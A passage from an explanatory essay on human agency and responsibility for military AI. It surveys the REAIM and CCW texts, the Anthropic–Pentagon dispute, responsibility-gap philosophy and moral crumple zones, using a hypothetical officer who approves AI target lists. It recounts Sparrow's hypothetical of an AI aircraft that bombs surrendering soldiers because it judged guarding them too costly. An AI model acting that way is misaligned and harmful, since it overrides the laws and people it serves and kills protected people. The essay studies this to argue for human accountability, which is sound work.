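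Enemy deception strengthens the case for human agency, as long as the officer has a source of information besides the software. People are easy to deceive too, as the Allies showed with inflatable tanks in the Second World War. An enemy can also leave no time for deliberation, as when the Phalanx has to shoot down incoming missiles. The case for a live human decision is weaker for such tasks than it is in a hospital.

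The effect of secrecy is harder to assess. Outsiders could criticise the Austrian formula because its designers had published it, but an air force won't publish its own. Green's public review would be difficult for the same reason. With fewer outside checks, more depends on insiders who can recognise a bad system and stop it, which strengthens the case for agency. But secrecy also makes agency harder to achieve, because the officer may not have clearance to see the intelligence behind an entry. It makes agency harder to verify too, because the public can't check an air force's claim that its officers exercise real judgment.

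Finally, military orders pass down a chain of command. An Austrian counsellor who ignores the score risks an awkward conversation with a manager, while a soldier who disobeys a lawful order risks a court martial. Soldiers must refuse clearly criminal orders, but an order to approve or reject forty targets within the hour isn't obviously criminal. This weakens the case for relying on the agency of the person at the screen, who had limited freedom before any software arrived, and strengthens the case for requiring agency further up the chain. A military hierarchy ought to make it easier than in a job centre to find the people who chose the software and decided that ninety seconds per target was enough.

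The state is above all of them. As Boutin explains, a state responsible for a violation of international law must make reparation, stop the wrongful conduct and offer appropriate guarantees that it won't happen again. It can owe all this to the victims of an unlawful strike even if no individual soldier was at fault. But guaranteeing that the violation won't happen again still requires people with agency, because a state can't credibly promise not to strike another bakery unless someone in its armed forces understands why the software selected this one and has the power to change the software.

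## Who puts human agency first, and what states have agreed

"Human agency" is mainly a researchers' phrase. Governments tend to write about judgment, control, responsibility or involvement. Some of the difference is only vocabulary, since a text can protect agency without using the word. But researchers usually start by asking what a person needs to decide well, while governments usually start from existing law and ask how much human involvement it requires.

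### Researchers who start from agency

The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, began a four-year project on the subject in September 2020, led by Bérénice Boutin. The DILEMA project's *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence* sets out the plan. The team would first study human agency to explain why people must keep control of military technology. It would then map which forms of control people need, at which stages and for which tasks, and work out how to build systems that respect those limits.

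The team's main conclusion was that human control must be guaranteed, but they assumed this in their plan and asked only why it was so. The project's existence is therefore no evidence for that conclusion. The project was better placed to pursue another of its aims, studying the less obvious ways in which AI reduces agency.

AutoPractices defines agency as requiring understanding, a timely choice and a real effect. Its approach is more practical because its toolkit contains habits and procedures that armed forces could adopt without waiting for a treaty.

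GC REAIM brought the idea closest to governments. Two of the three guiding principles in its 2025 report mention agency. One requires developers to design and test systems with the explicit aim of "safeguarding human agency, responsibility, and accountability", and the other requires institutions to give people the training and tools to exercise "informed human agency". The third requires military AI to comply with international law.

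The principle for developers also requires that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". On its own, this would make the officer with the forty targets answer for a bakery she had no chance of recognising. The principle is reasonable only when combined with the one about training and tools, and even that one includes no requirement about time.

The report's summary of the commission's five core recommendations does not use the word "agency". The commission wants a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human *control*, and national policies that guarantee human *responsibility* throughout a system's life. It seems to use "agency" for the goal and more familiar words for what it wants governments to promise.

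The people involved overlap. Bode sat on the commission's expert advisory group, and the report cites Bode's policy brief where it introduces its questions about agency. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the two philosophers behind tracking and tracing, was a commissioner and helped draft the report. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons, also helped draft it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, although Horowitz's involvement suggests that at least one person close to American policy accepts the word "agency".

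### The words in the states' texts

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement, and it began its final year with the draft in its *Rolling text* (2025).

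The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies only to the American defence department. The REAIM ("responsible AI in the military domain") summits cover all military AI. They produced a Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024 and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

| Text | Main words for the human role | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | human responsibility, human-machine interaction | CCW parties, by consensus |
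| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | appropriate levels of human judgment | US defence department |
| Call to Action, 2023 | human responsibility, human oversight | 58 states |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | human involvement, judgment and control | 63 states |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | human judgement, human involvement, accountability | 35 states |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | context-appropriate human judgement and control | nobody finally |
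| Expert group's final report, September 2026 | control and human judgment | CCW parties, by consensus |

None of these is a treaty, and agency isn't the main term in any of them. The word doesn't appear in the *Pathways to Action* or the December draft.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* nevertheless best fits the officer's situation, because it deals with decision support. Under it, such software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much people are involved should depend on the context, the task, the system, and human factors "such as training and fatigue". Staff should receive structured training before they use a system, so that they understand what it can and can't do. States and individuals, rather than machines, bear legal and ethical responsibility.

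An air force that followed this advice would help the officer understand her software, but wouldn't necessarily give her more than ninety seconds. The 2026 text lists "more timely" decisions among the benefits of AI but doesn't call for enough time to think. The Call to Action had at least acknowledged that people who oversee AI have limited time and capacity.

The drafters in A Coruña took note of GC REAIM's report and singled out what they liked: responsibility by design, governance based on risk, and mechanisms for oversight and accountability. They didn't mention agency, though it appears in two of the report's three guiding principles. The omission may have been accidental, or they may have wanted to avoid a term with no settled meaning.

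Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit endorsed the text, Reuters reported. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among them. The United States and China did not endorse it, although the United States had endorsed both earlier texts and China had endorsed the first. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

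The UN General Assembly has dealt with military AI in more general terms. Its 2024 resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. The Secretary-General then collected states' views in a report, and the Assembly followed with resolution 80/58 in 2025. Neither resolution sets a standard for what an operator must understand or how much time she must have. A separate Assembly resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that humanitarian and human rights law apply to those weapons.

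### How the Geneva text changed

The experts in Geneva came closer to a standard but then retreated from it. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts' November 2024 draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human control and judgement".

By December 2025, a new draft had dropped that ban. It described human judgement and control as "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of a weapon complied with international law. The ban would have made any weapon without human control illegal, however well it performed. Because the later wording treats control as a means of obeying the law, a government could argue that only a little control is appropriate for a very accurate weapon.

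The December draft was still detailed. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. They should make sure that someone could deactivate a weapon in time, or that it would deactivate itself. They should test weapons realistically, train commanders and operators in what the weapons could and couldn't do, and reduce automation bias. An army that did all this would give its commanders much of what AutoPractices means by agency.

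Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented a revised version in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegates that one change was to ensure that "it can be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

This is a large concession for anyone who cares about agency. A thick manual makes a weapon understandable, but it gives the officer no agency until she understands the weapon. In den Bosch had a point, since a government can provide a manual and a course but can't guarantee what anyone learns. But it can examine people before it lets them use a weapon, much as air forces examine pilots.

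According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted in the last days on further changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability matters most for human agency, because a person using an unpredictable weapon cannot foresee what it will do.

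The requirement of control and judgment stayed in the text, but delegates described it differently. The American and Turkish delegates both spoke of "control and human judgment", a word order in which "human" need only apply to the judgment. That would suit the United States, which had refused the term "human control" in March. The French delegate welcomed the text as confirming that humans exercise control over autonomous systems. The word order may be a minor detail, but each side could interpret the text in its own way.

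The officer would gain nothing from either reading. The experts' text covers autonomous weapons, and her software only recommends targets.

### What governments want, and why

A government's choice of words does not reliably show what it would accept in a treaty. At a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Russia considers existing law sufficient, sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

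The United States, which avoids the phrase, also prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate wanted the experts to spend more time on how existing rules apply to these weapons and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Meanwhile, the delegate wanted states to tell each other how they carry out their obligations, to keep the discussion up to date with the technology and build confidence. The United States asked for more meetings over several years to do this work, which would be useful but slow.

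China supports further rules as long as every party agrees to them. In a 2022 proposal, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states should ban, from acceptable ones. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it met several conditions, including being impossible to stop once started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict them little.

India doesn't want rules that stigmatise the technology or obstruct legitimate research, and points out that countries face different threats. Türkiye went further just before the experts adopted their report, putting on record in a United Nations transcript its understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement.

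Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. They thought the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting. Austria's delegate worried that without common rules, countries would each interpret the law in their own way and weaken it. Panama doubted that a group without a mandate to negotiate was worth its cost after ten years of similar discussions, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days at most if it continued on the old terms.

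The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, with limits that go beyond existing law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also thinks police forces or criminals might eventually obtain them.

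The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It illustrates the risk of allowing other targets with the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back on its normal route by the time the weapon strikes.

These two limits apply no matter how much agency anyone has. Even a well-trained commander with plenty of time would be forbidden to use an autonomous weapon against people. The limits also make agency easier to achieve, because a commander can predict a weapon's behavior far better among warships than in a town.

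Campaigners come closest to the researchers' argument that responsibility requires agency, though they use the word "control". In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition told the experts that real responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. It counts users' working understanding of a system as a key part of that control. This is nearly the same argument, and the choice of word makes little difference to it.

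### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The CCW's review conference had to decide what to do with the experts' text. On 21 November 2026, after five days of talks, the parties gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to write an international instrument on autonomous weapons, with work to take place in 2027 and 2028. They have not decided whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that everyone settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

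Swiss officials called this a significant step forward and argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The New Indian Express quotes Stop Killer Robots calling the mandate "watered-down" and Human Rights Watch calling the outcome disappointing.

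The decision goes beyond the old mandate because the experts now have to write an instrument, not only its elements. Thöni expects them to work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which it allows with restrictions. But the rule that stopped a treaty mandate in November still applies, so any party can block a binding text in 2028.

Support for a treaty has grown in the meantime. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members. In November, Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because JURIST describes the 98 as states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. But a majority can't outvote the minority, which includes states with some of the most advanced autonomous weapons.

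### A company's limits and the Pentagon's

While diplomats debated limits on military AI, the American company Anthropic tried to restrict how its own government used its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

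The dispute became public in early 2026. When Anthropic held to its two limits in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, who headed the Pentagon, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence. He objected to them mainly because current models weren't reliable enough. Unlike the claim that responsibility requires agency, this objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

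The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already governed these uses, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. The objection to a supplier veto is strong in a democracy. But the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the department can rewrite it at any time. A company that wanted to rule out autonomous weapons for now therefore got little assurance from the phrase "any lawful purpose".

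### Whether "responsible use" displaces a ban

Some people who want a ban distrust the language of responsible use. A summit on using military AI responsibly starts from the assumption that armed forces will use it. Delegates can discuss how to train operators, but have little room to discuss whether a weapon that seeks out and attacks people should exist. A government that has endorsed the summit's text can then cite it to anyone who asks for a ban, much as the agencies Green describes defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its decisions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on human control and "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" at the experts' September session.

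The American position lends some support to this worry. In Geneva, the United States recommended voluntary exchanges of national practice as "beneficial" in themselves. Such exchanges could become a substitute for rules if the talks go on long enough.

The other evidence supports this worry less. The number of states that want negotiations reached a record high during the years of the REAIM summits. Russia and the United States both helped to block a treaty mandate. Russia had never endorsed a REAIM text, and the United States had declined to endorse the latest one nine months earlier. Their reluctance to accept binding limits explains the outcome better than the wording of a summit declaration does.

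Defenders of the language of responsible use can also argue that it doesn't compete with a treaty. The REAIM text describes the summits as a complement to other initiatives, and GC REAIM asks for a binding agreement on nuclear weapons. More importantly, a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out most military AI. Even the strictest ban that campaigners have proposed in Geneva wouldn't cover the software that put the bakery on the officer's list, because a person approves each strike. The *Pathways to Action* does apply to that software, but it only invites governments to act, and the officer's government may be one of the fifty at the summit that didn't endorse it.

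## Why responsibility is said to require agency

Governments disagree about human control, but nearly all of them accept that people must remain responsible for military force. Many researchers think this commits them to human agency as well. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Armed forces use force responsibly only if someone can answer for it.
2. A person can answer only for what she could know about and affect.
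3. A machine can't answer for anything.
4. AI can take over the knowing or the deciding.

If all this is true, anyone who wants to use such a system responsibly must first make sure that some person still has agency over it. This leaves open whether that person must be the officer with the forty targets or could be the general who chose her software, and many of the objections are about that question.

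### Why someone has to answer

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly. It may have bombed them because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

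In Sparrow's view, nobody can fight a just war unless someone is responsible for the deaths in it. Killing enemies when no one will take responsibility means treating them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. The laws of war also need a responsible person, because a rule against attacking civilians has to bind somebody, and courts can't deter war crimes if they can never convict anyone.

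Critics have answers to some of these arguments. The roboticist Ronald Arkin would accept robots in war as long as they cause fewer deaths than human soldiers do. The bakers at entry 17 might agree, since holding someone responsible would do little for them after their deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, doubt that a robot's attack is disrespectful in itself. They expect people to get used to robots, as they did to artillery.

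But neither reply addresses the relatives' concern. Even if the system is right 99 times in 100, a family that loses someone in the hundredth case still wants to know why that person died, and the success rate doesn't explain it.

Sparrow objects to weapons that *typically* leave no one responsible for the deaths they cause, and thinks anti-personnel mines are already like this. He doesn't require someone to be responsible for every death, since accidents happen in war and sometimes nobody is to blame.

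### What a person needs before she can answer

Aristotle thought that both force and ignorance could excuse a person, and most philosophers still hold that responsibility requires control and knowledge. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that to be responsible, a person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely among alternatives.

One of Matthias's examples is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm. The picture is bad and the radio signal takes 20 minutes, so the vehicle falls into a hole before the technician can do anything. Nobody would hold the technician responsible.

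Matthias also explains why people usually blame the user of a machine and only sometimes its maker. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. By explaining in a manual what a machine will do, the manufacturer gives the user the same kind of knowledge, and so hands over control and therefore responsibility.

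In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, Devitt applies similar conditions to soldiers who work with AI. To deserve blame, a soldier must know the situation, be able to intervene, and make the decision herself. A soldier who has been misinformed or coerced doesn't meet these conditions, unless her ignorance is her own doing.

On this account, the officer isn't to blame for the strike on the bakery if nobody told her about the trucks, unless she skipped the training that covered them. She was reckless if she suspected the problem and approved the strike anyway, and negligent if she had time to consider whether civilians might be inside but didn't.

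One objection is that people take responsibility for things they couldn't have known or prevented. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that a bystander won't, and most people would think less of him if he didn't. He may want to apologise, or do something for the family. But he doesn't deserve punishment, so the example shows only that responsibility involves more than blame.

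"Answering" for something can also mean just explaining it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes culpability, which means deserving blame, from moral accountability, which is a duty to explain your reasons to others. The officer can explain only that the software gave the warehouse 0.91 and the pictures showed trucks. The bakers' relatives would be right to find this unsatisfying, because she is just repeating the software's output. Without knowledge and control, she can't deserve the blame or explain much.

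### Why the machine can't answer

Sparrow thinks that we can sensibly hold something responsible only if we can sensibly punish it, and that punishment has to involve suffering. Soldiers could smash a robot or, if it earned wages, stop paying it, but a grieving relative wouldn't accept either as punishment. If the robot really could suffer, it would be a moral person. Sending it to war in place of a soldier would then spare nobody, because its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

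This argument depends heavily on suffering. But people also blame companies and states, which have no feelings apart from those of their members. Toni Erskine, a theorist of international relations, thinks this blame is justified. She considers states and companies moral agents because they can deliberate, reflect on what they have done and act on their conclusions. On her view, a machine's lack of feelings doesn't rule out moral agency.

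According to Erskine, present machines lack "reflexive autonomy". A machine with reflexive autonomy could examine the instructions its makers gave it, change them, and act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx finds, tracks and shoots down missiles without help, but it can't consider whether it ought to. Its goals are those of the people who built it and switched it on.

This line is harder to draw for newer software. Devitt mentions agents built on language models that can divide a goal into smaller ones and, if told to, question their own assumptions. That is a kind of reflection, but mainly on how to reach a goal someone else has set. Simpson and Müller suggest that makers and users lose their responsibility for a system only once it can choose its own ends.

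Erskine takes no position on whether a machine could ever have reflexive autonomy, so the premise may not hold forever. Armed forces might not want such a machine anyway, because if it could really choose, it could choose to break the laws of war.

Many people blame machines anyway. Oimann and Salatino (2025), of the Belgian Royal Military Academy, discuss the evidence in "Command responsibility in military AI contexts" (*AI and Ethics*). In one experiment, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave Sparrow's story about the surrendering soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States, who were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible.

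This is evidence about people rather than weapons, but if the public is willing to blame a machine, commanders have a reason to give machines the jobs that are likely to go wrong. Oimann and Salatino call this strategic moral scapegoating.

### How AI takes over the knowing and the deciding

Matthias describes an office tower with lifts that learn. They adjust to the building's traffic, so during a conference on the 34th floor, for example, idle lifts wait there. One day a lift strands an executive for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting.

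The manufacturer can say that nobody there could have predicted this, because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Mistakes are also part of how the lift learns. It tries things out and keeps what works, and it would stop improving if it never tried anything that failed. If it uses a neural network, engineers can test what it does but can't tell what it has learned by inspecting the network.

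A manual for a learning machine can't tell the user exactly what the machine will do. The manufacturer therefore no longer has full control to hand over to the user. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either accept such gaps or give up learning machines, and that giving them up isn't realistic.

The officer's software may be a less extreme case than the lift. If the air force stops it from learning once it is in service, it will at least keep behaving the same way. But the officer still can't see that it had already learned to look for trucks.

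Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that learning is only one source of the problem. Large bureaucracies had responsibility gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each decision that none of them has much knowledge of the whole or control over it. AI adds more contributors, such as software companies and data suppliers, and makes their contributions harder to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four gaps, each of which could occur at entry 17:

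- **Culpability:** everyone involved has a good excuse. The developers had never heard of the bakery, and the officer had never heard about the trucks.
- **Moral accountability:** people can't explain their own decisions. The officer can't tell the bakers' relatives why the software picked that building.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from their government. A parliamentary committee asks the air force what happened, and the air force replies that the supplier keeps the details secret.
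- **Active responsibility:** people don't see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Soldiers may know the law perfectly well and still use a new weapon illegally because of poor training or pressure from superiors.

People who can always use these gaps to excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation.

Keeping a person at the final step doesn't necessarily close any of them. Sparrow thought that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he saw a version of it in that case too. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is responsible for the result. The officer who relies on her list is in the same position.

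### Blaming whoever chose the system

There may be no responsibility gap, because somebody decided to use a system that nobody understood. Simpson and Müller argue for this using Sparrow's comparison of robots to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be responsible for what they do. Sparrow concluded that when child soldiers kill civilians, no one is responsible.

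Simpson and Müller find this implausible. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, had children abducted and armed, and is responsible for the killings they carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, such as by handing a learner driver the keys and walking away. A general who deploys a robot that isn't fit for its task is negligent in the same way.

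Sparrow partly agrees. Whoever fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow thinks existing autonomous weapons are similar enough for the same reasoning to apply. But if future weapons really choose their own targets, Sparrow thinks it would eventually be unfair to blame a commander for those choices.

Oimann and Salatino separate responsibility for using a machine from responsibility for what it does. A commander who sends out a risky weapon is responsible for taking the risk. But if the weapon bombs surrendering soldiers, the commander hasn't done the same thing as a pilot who bombs them on purpose. Some of the blame the pilot would have deserved seems to belong to nobody.

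They also report a good reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who see no reason why the two cases should involve the same amount of blame. If a falling rock kills a hiker, nobody asks who should bear the blame that a murderer would have borne. Less blame in total is a gap only if somebody is escaping blame they deserve.

This denial of the responsibility gap may well succeed, but it still requires agency in whoever decides to adopt a system, though not in whoever operates it. The commander is negligent only if she could have found out that the system was unreliable and was free to refuse it. If the supplier hid the problem with the trucks, or the government ordered her to use the software regardless, she has the same excuses as the officer.

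### Commanders and institutions

Armed forces already expect commanders to answer for other people's actions, and some have extended this to AI. The Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* quotes the American defence department's 2020 principles, which tell people to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible" for AI systems and their outcomes. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, holds that commanders must exercise command responsibility for AI target recommendations even though they didn't build the system. A rule like this can make a commander responsible, but it can't give her the knowledge and control that would make that responsibility fair.

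Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they had actual control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Oimann and Salatino think that treating a machine as the subordinate is sound in theory but worrying in practice.

The knowledge requirement is probably the hardest to meet. An experienced commander has a fair idea of how tired or frightened soldiers make mistakes, but may have no idea how an image classifier makes them.

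Oimann and Salatino cite the trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita as an example of a court being lax about these conditions. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced him to death for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them, and he said that communications had broken down. The verdict is still controversial because it is so doubtful that he had the necessary knowledge and control.

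Commanders may also feel less responsible than they are. In a 2018 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, volunteers playing commanders told other volunteers to give someone painful electric shocks. The researchers measured participants' sense of agency by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Both the commanders and those who obeyed them showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted on their own decision.

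The experiment is a reason not to assume that a commander will supervise a system carefully just because she is formally responsible for it. But it took place in a laboratory rather than in war, and it concerned the *sense* of agency, which is different from agency as AutoPractices defines it. Oimann and Salatino also point out that not feeling responsible is no excuse.

In Kneer and Christen's study of public reactions, participants held a commander who sent a robot at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, and in Germany and the United States they held her more responsible. But they blamed the commander who sent the robot less than they blamed a human pilot who committed the crime himself.

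Institutions might be held responsible when individuals can't be. Devitt follows the political scientist Neta Crawford in treating military organisations as morally responsible alongside their members. Some philosophers object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame, but on Erskine's account it doesn't need to. Like a state, an air force can make amends for the bakery even if no individual deserves blame.

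This weakens the case for requiring the officer's own agency, but someone in the air force must still be able to explain to the relatives why the software selected a bakery as a target.

### Accidents without a culprit

Simpson and Müller also argue that some deaths are nobody's fault, even when a machine causes them. They compare weapons to bridges. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, there may be no one to blame, because a bridge strong enough to survive it would have been a waste of money.

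They use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability a system ought to have. A weapon that meets that level may still kill some civilians without anyone being blameworthy. The level could even allow one civilian death for every hundred combatants, provided that the weapon puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

Fewer deaths in total wouldn't be enough, as an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman shows. In a population of 20 million, everyone starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger. The government can choose among four policies:

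| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Help everyone unequally | none for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Endangering a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it makes a million people five times less safe. Reducing everyone's risk unequally makes no one less safe. Simpson and Müller think good enough robots would do this. The attacker's soldiers would face no risk, and civilians on the other side would face less than they do now. It would be fairer to share the remaining risk equally, but the technology doesn't make that possible.

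Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps in blame are unavoidable and even fine. But they object that Simpson and Müller assume someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI, as engineers do for bridges, when that is the point in dispute. Engineers know how much water a bridge can withstand, but nobody in the officer's air force knew that the software would fail on buildings with deliveries at night.

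The strike on the bakery would also be a strange sort of accident, because the fault was in the software from the beginning and would have shown up again wherever people work at night. Devitt uses Crawford's distinction between three kinds of harm: genuine accidents, harm that results from an organisation's own rules and procedures, and harm that the organisation foresees and accepts as militarily necessary. Crawford thinks armed forces often call the second kind accidental when they could have prevented it by changing their procedures. Somebody therefore has to be able to tell harm of this kind from a genuine accident.

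The argument about accidents shows that someone need not be to blame for every death, though Sparrow never claimed otherwise. It also shows that responsible use might not require the officer to have any agency over individual targets. But Simpson and Müller's argument still depends on people who can set the tolerance level, test weapons against it and refuse to license the ones that fail. They say governments have a duty to do this and are blameworthy if they don't.

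### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find someone to blame for a disaster. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that they often blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

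One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

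Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. In another of the cases, the operator made a serious one. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

Devitt adds details that make the driver's failure less surprising. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, so the driver had nobody to talk to and nobody else was watching the road. The company had also made the safety system less sensitive because its alarms distracted drivers. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

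The officer could easily end up in the same position. Devitt notes that Palantir advertises its military AI platform as creating a secure digital record of what operators and AI do. Such a record could help investigators, but it could also make the officer easy to blame, since it would show that she approved entry 17 and might not show that she had never heard about the trucks. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability in this way.

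This makes agency a matter of fairness to soldiers as well as to their victims. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons will be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer who has to answer for something she couldn't control. An air force can't fairly hold the officer responsible for the bakery strike if she had only ninety seconds and a score to go on. It could avoid that unfairness by not blaming her, but if it also accepts that somebody must answer for the strike, it has to find someone who had the knowledge and power to prevent it, or give her that knowledge and power.

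Clearing her of blame may not be enough for her, either. Devitt calls soldiers like her "cooked apples", decent people whom the armed forces have put in an impossible position. The term distinguishes them from "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", whom war has left unable to make sound decisions. Some cooked apples may suffer moral injury, the psychological harm of having taken part in something they believe was wrong, even if everyone tells them it wasn't their fault.

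There is little evidence on how common such moral injury would be. Most drone pilots have neither moral injury nor post-traumatic stress disorder. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which about 6% of drone pilots had the disorder, but that isn't the same as moral injury, and the study wasn't about AI.

Devitt proposes that armed forces assess AI as they would any other workplace hazard. They could also add questions about responsibility to an existing interview method, in which staff talk through how they made a difficult decision. If, after an exercise, the air force had asked the officer which of her forty decisions she felt able to answer for, it might have found the problem before the bakery was on the list.

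## Legal duties that are addressed to people

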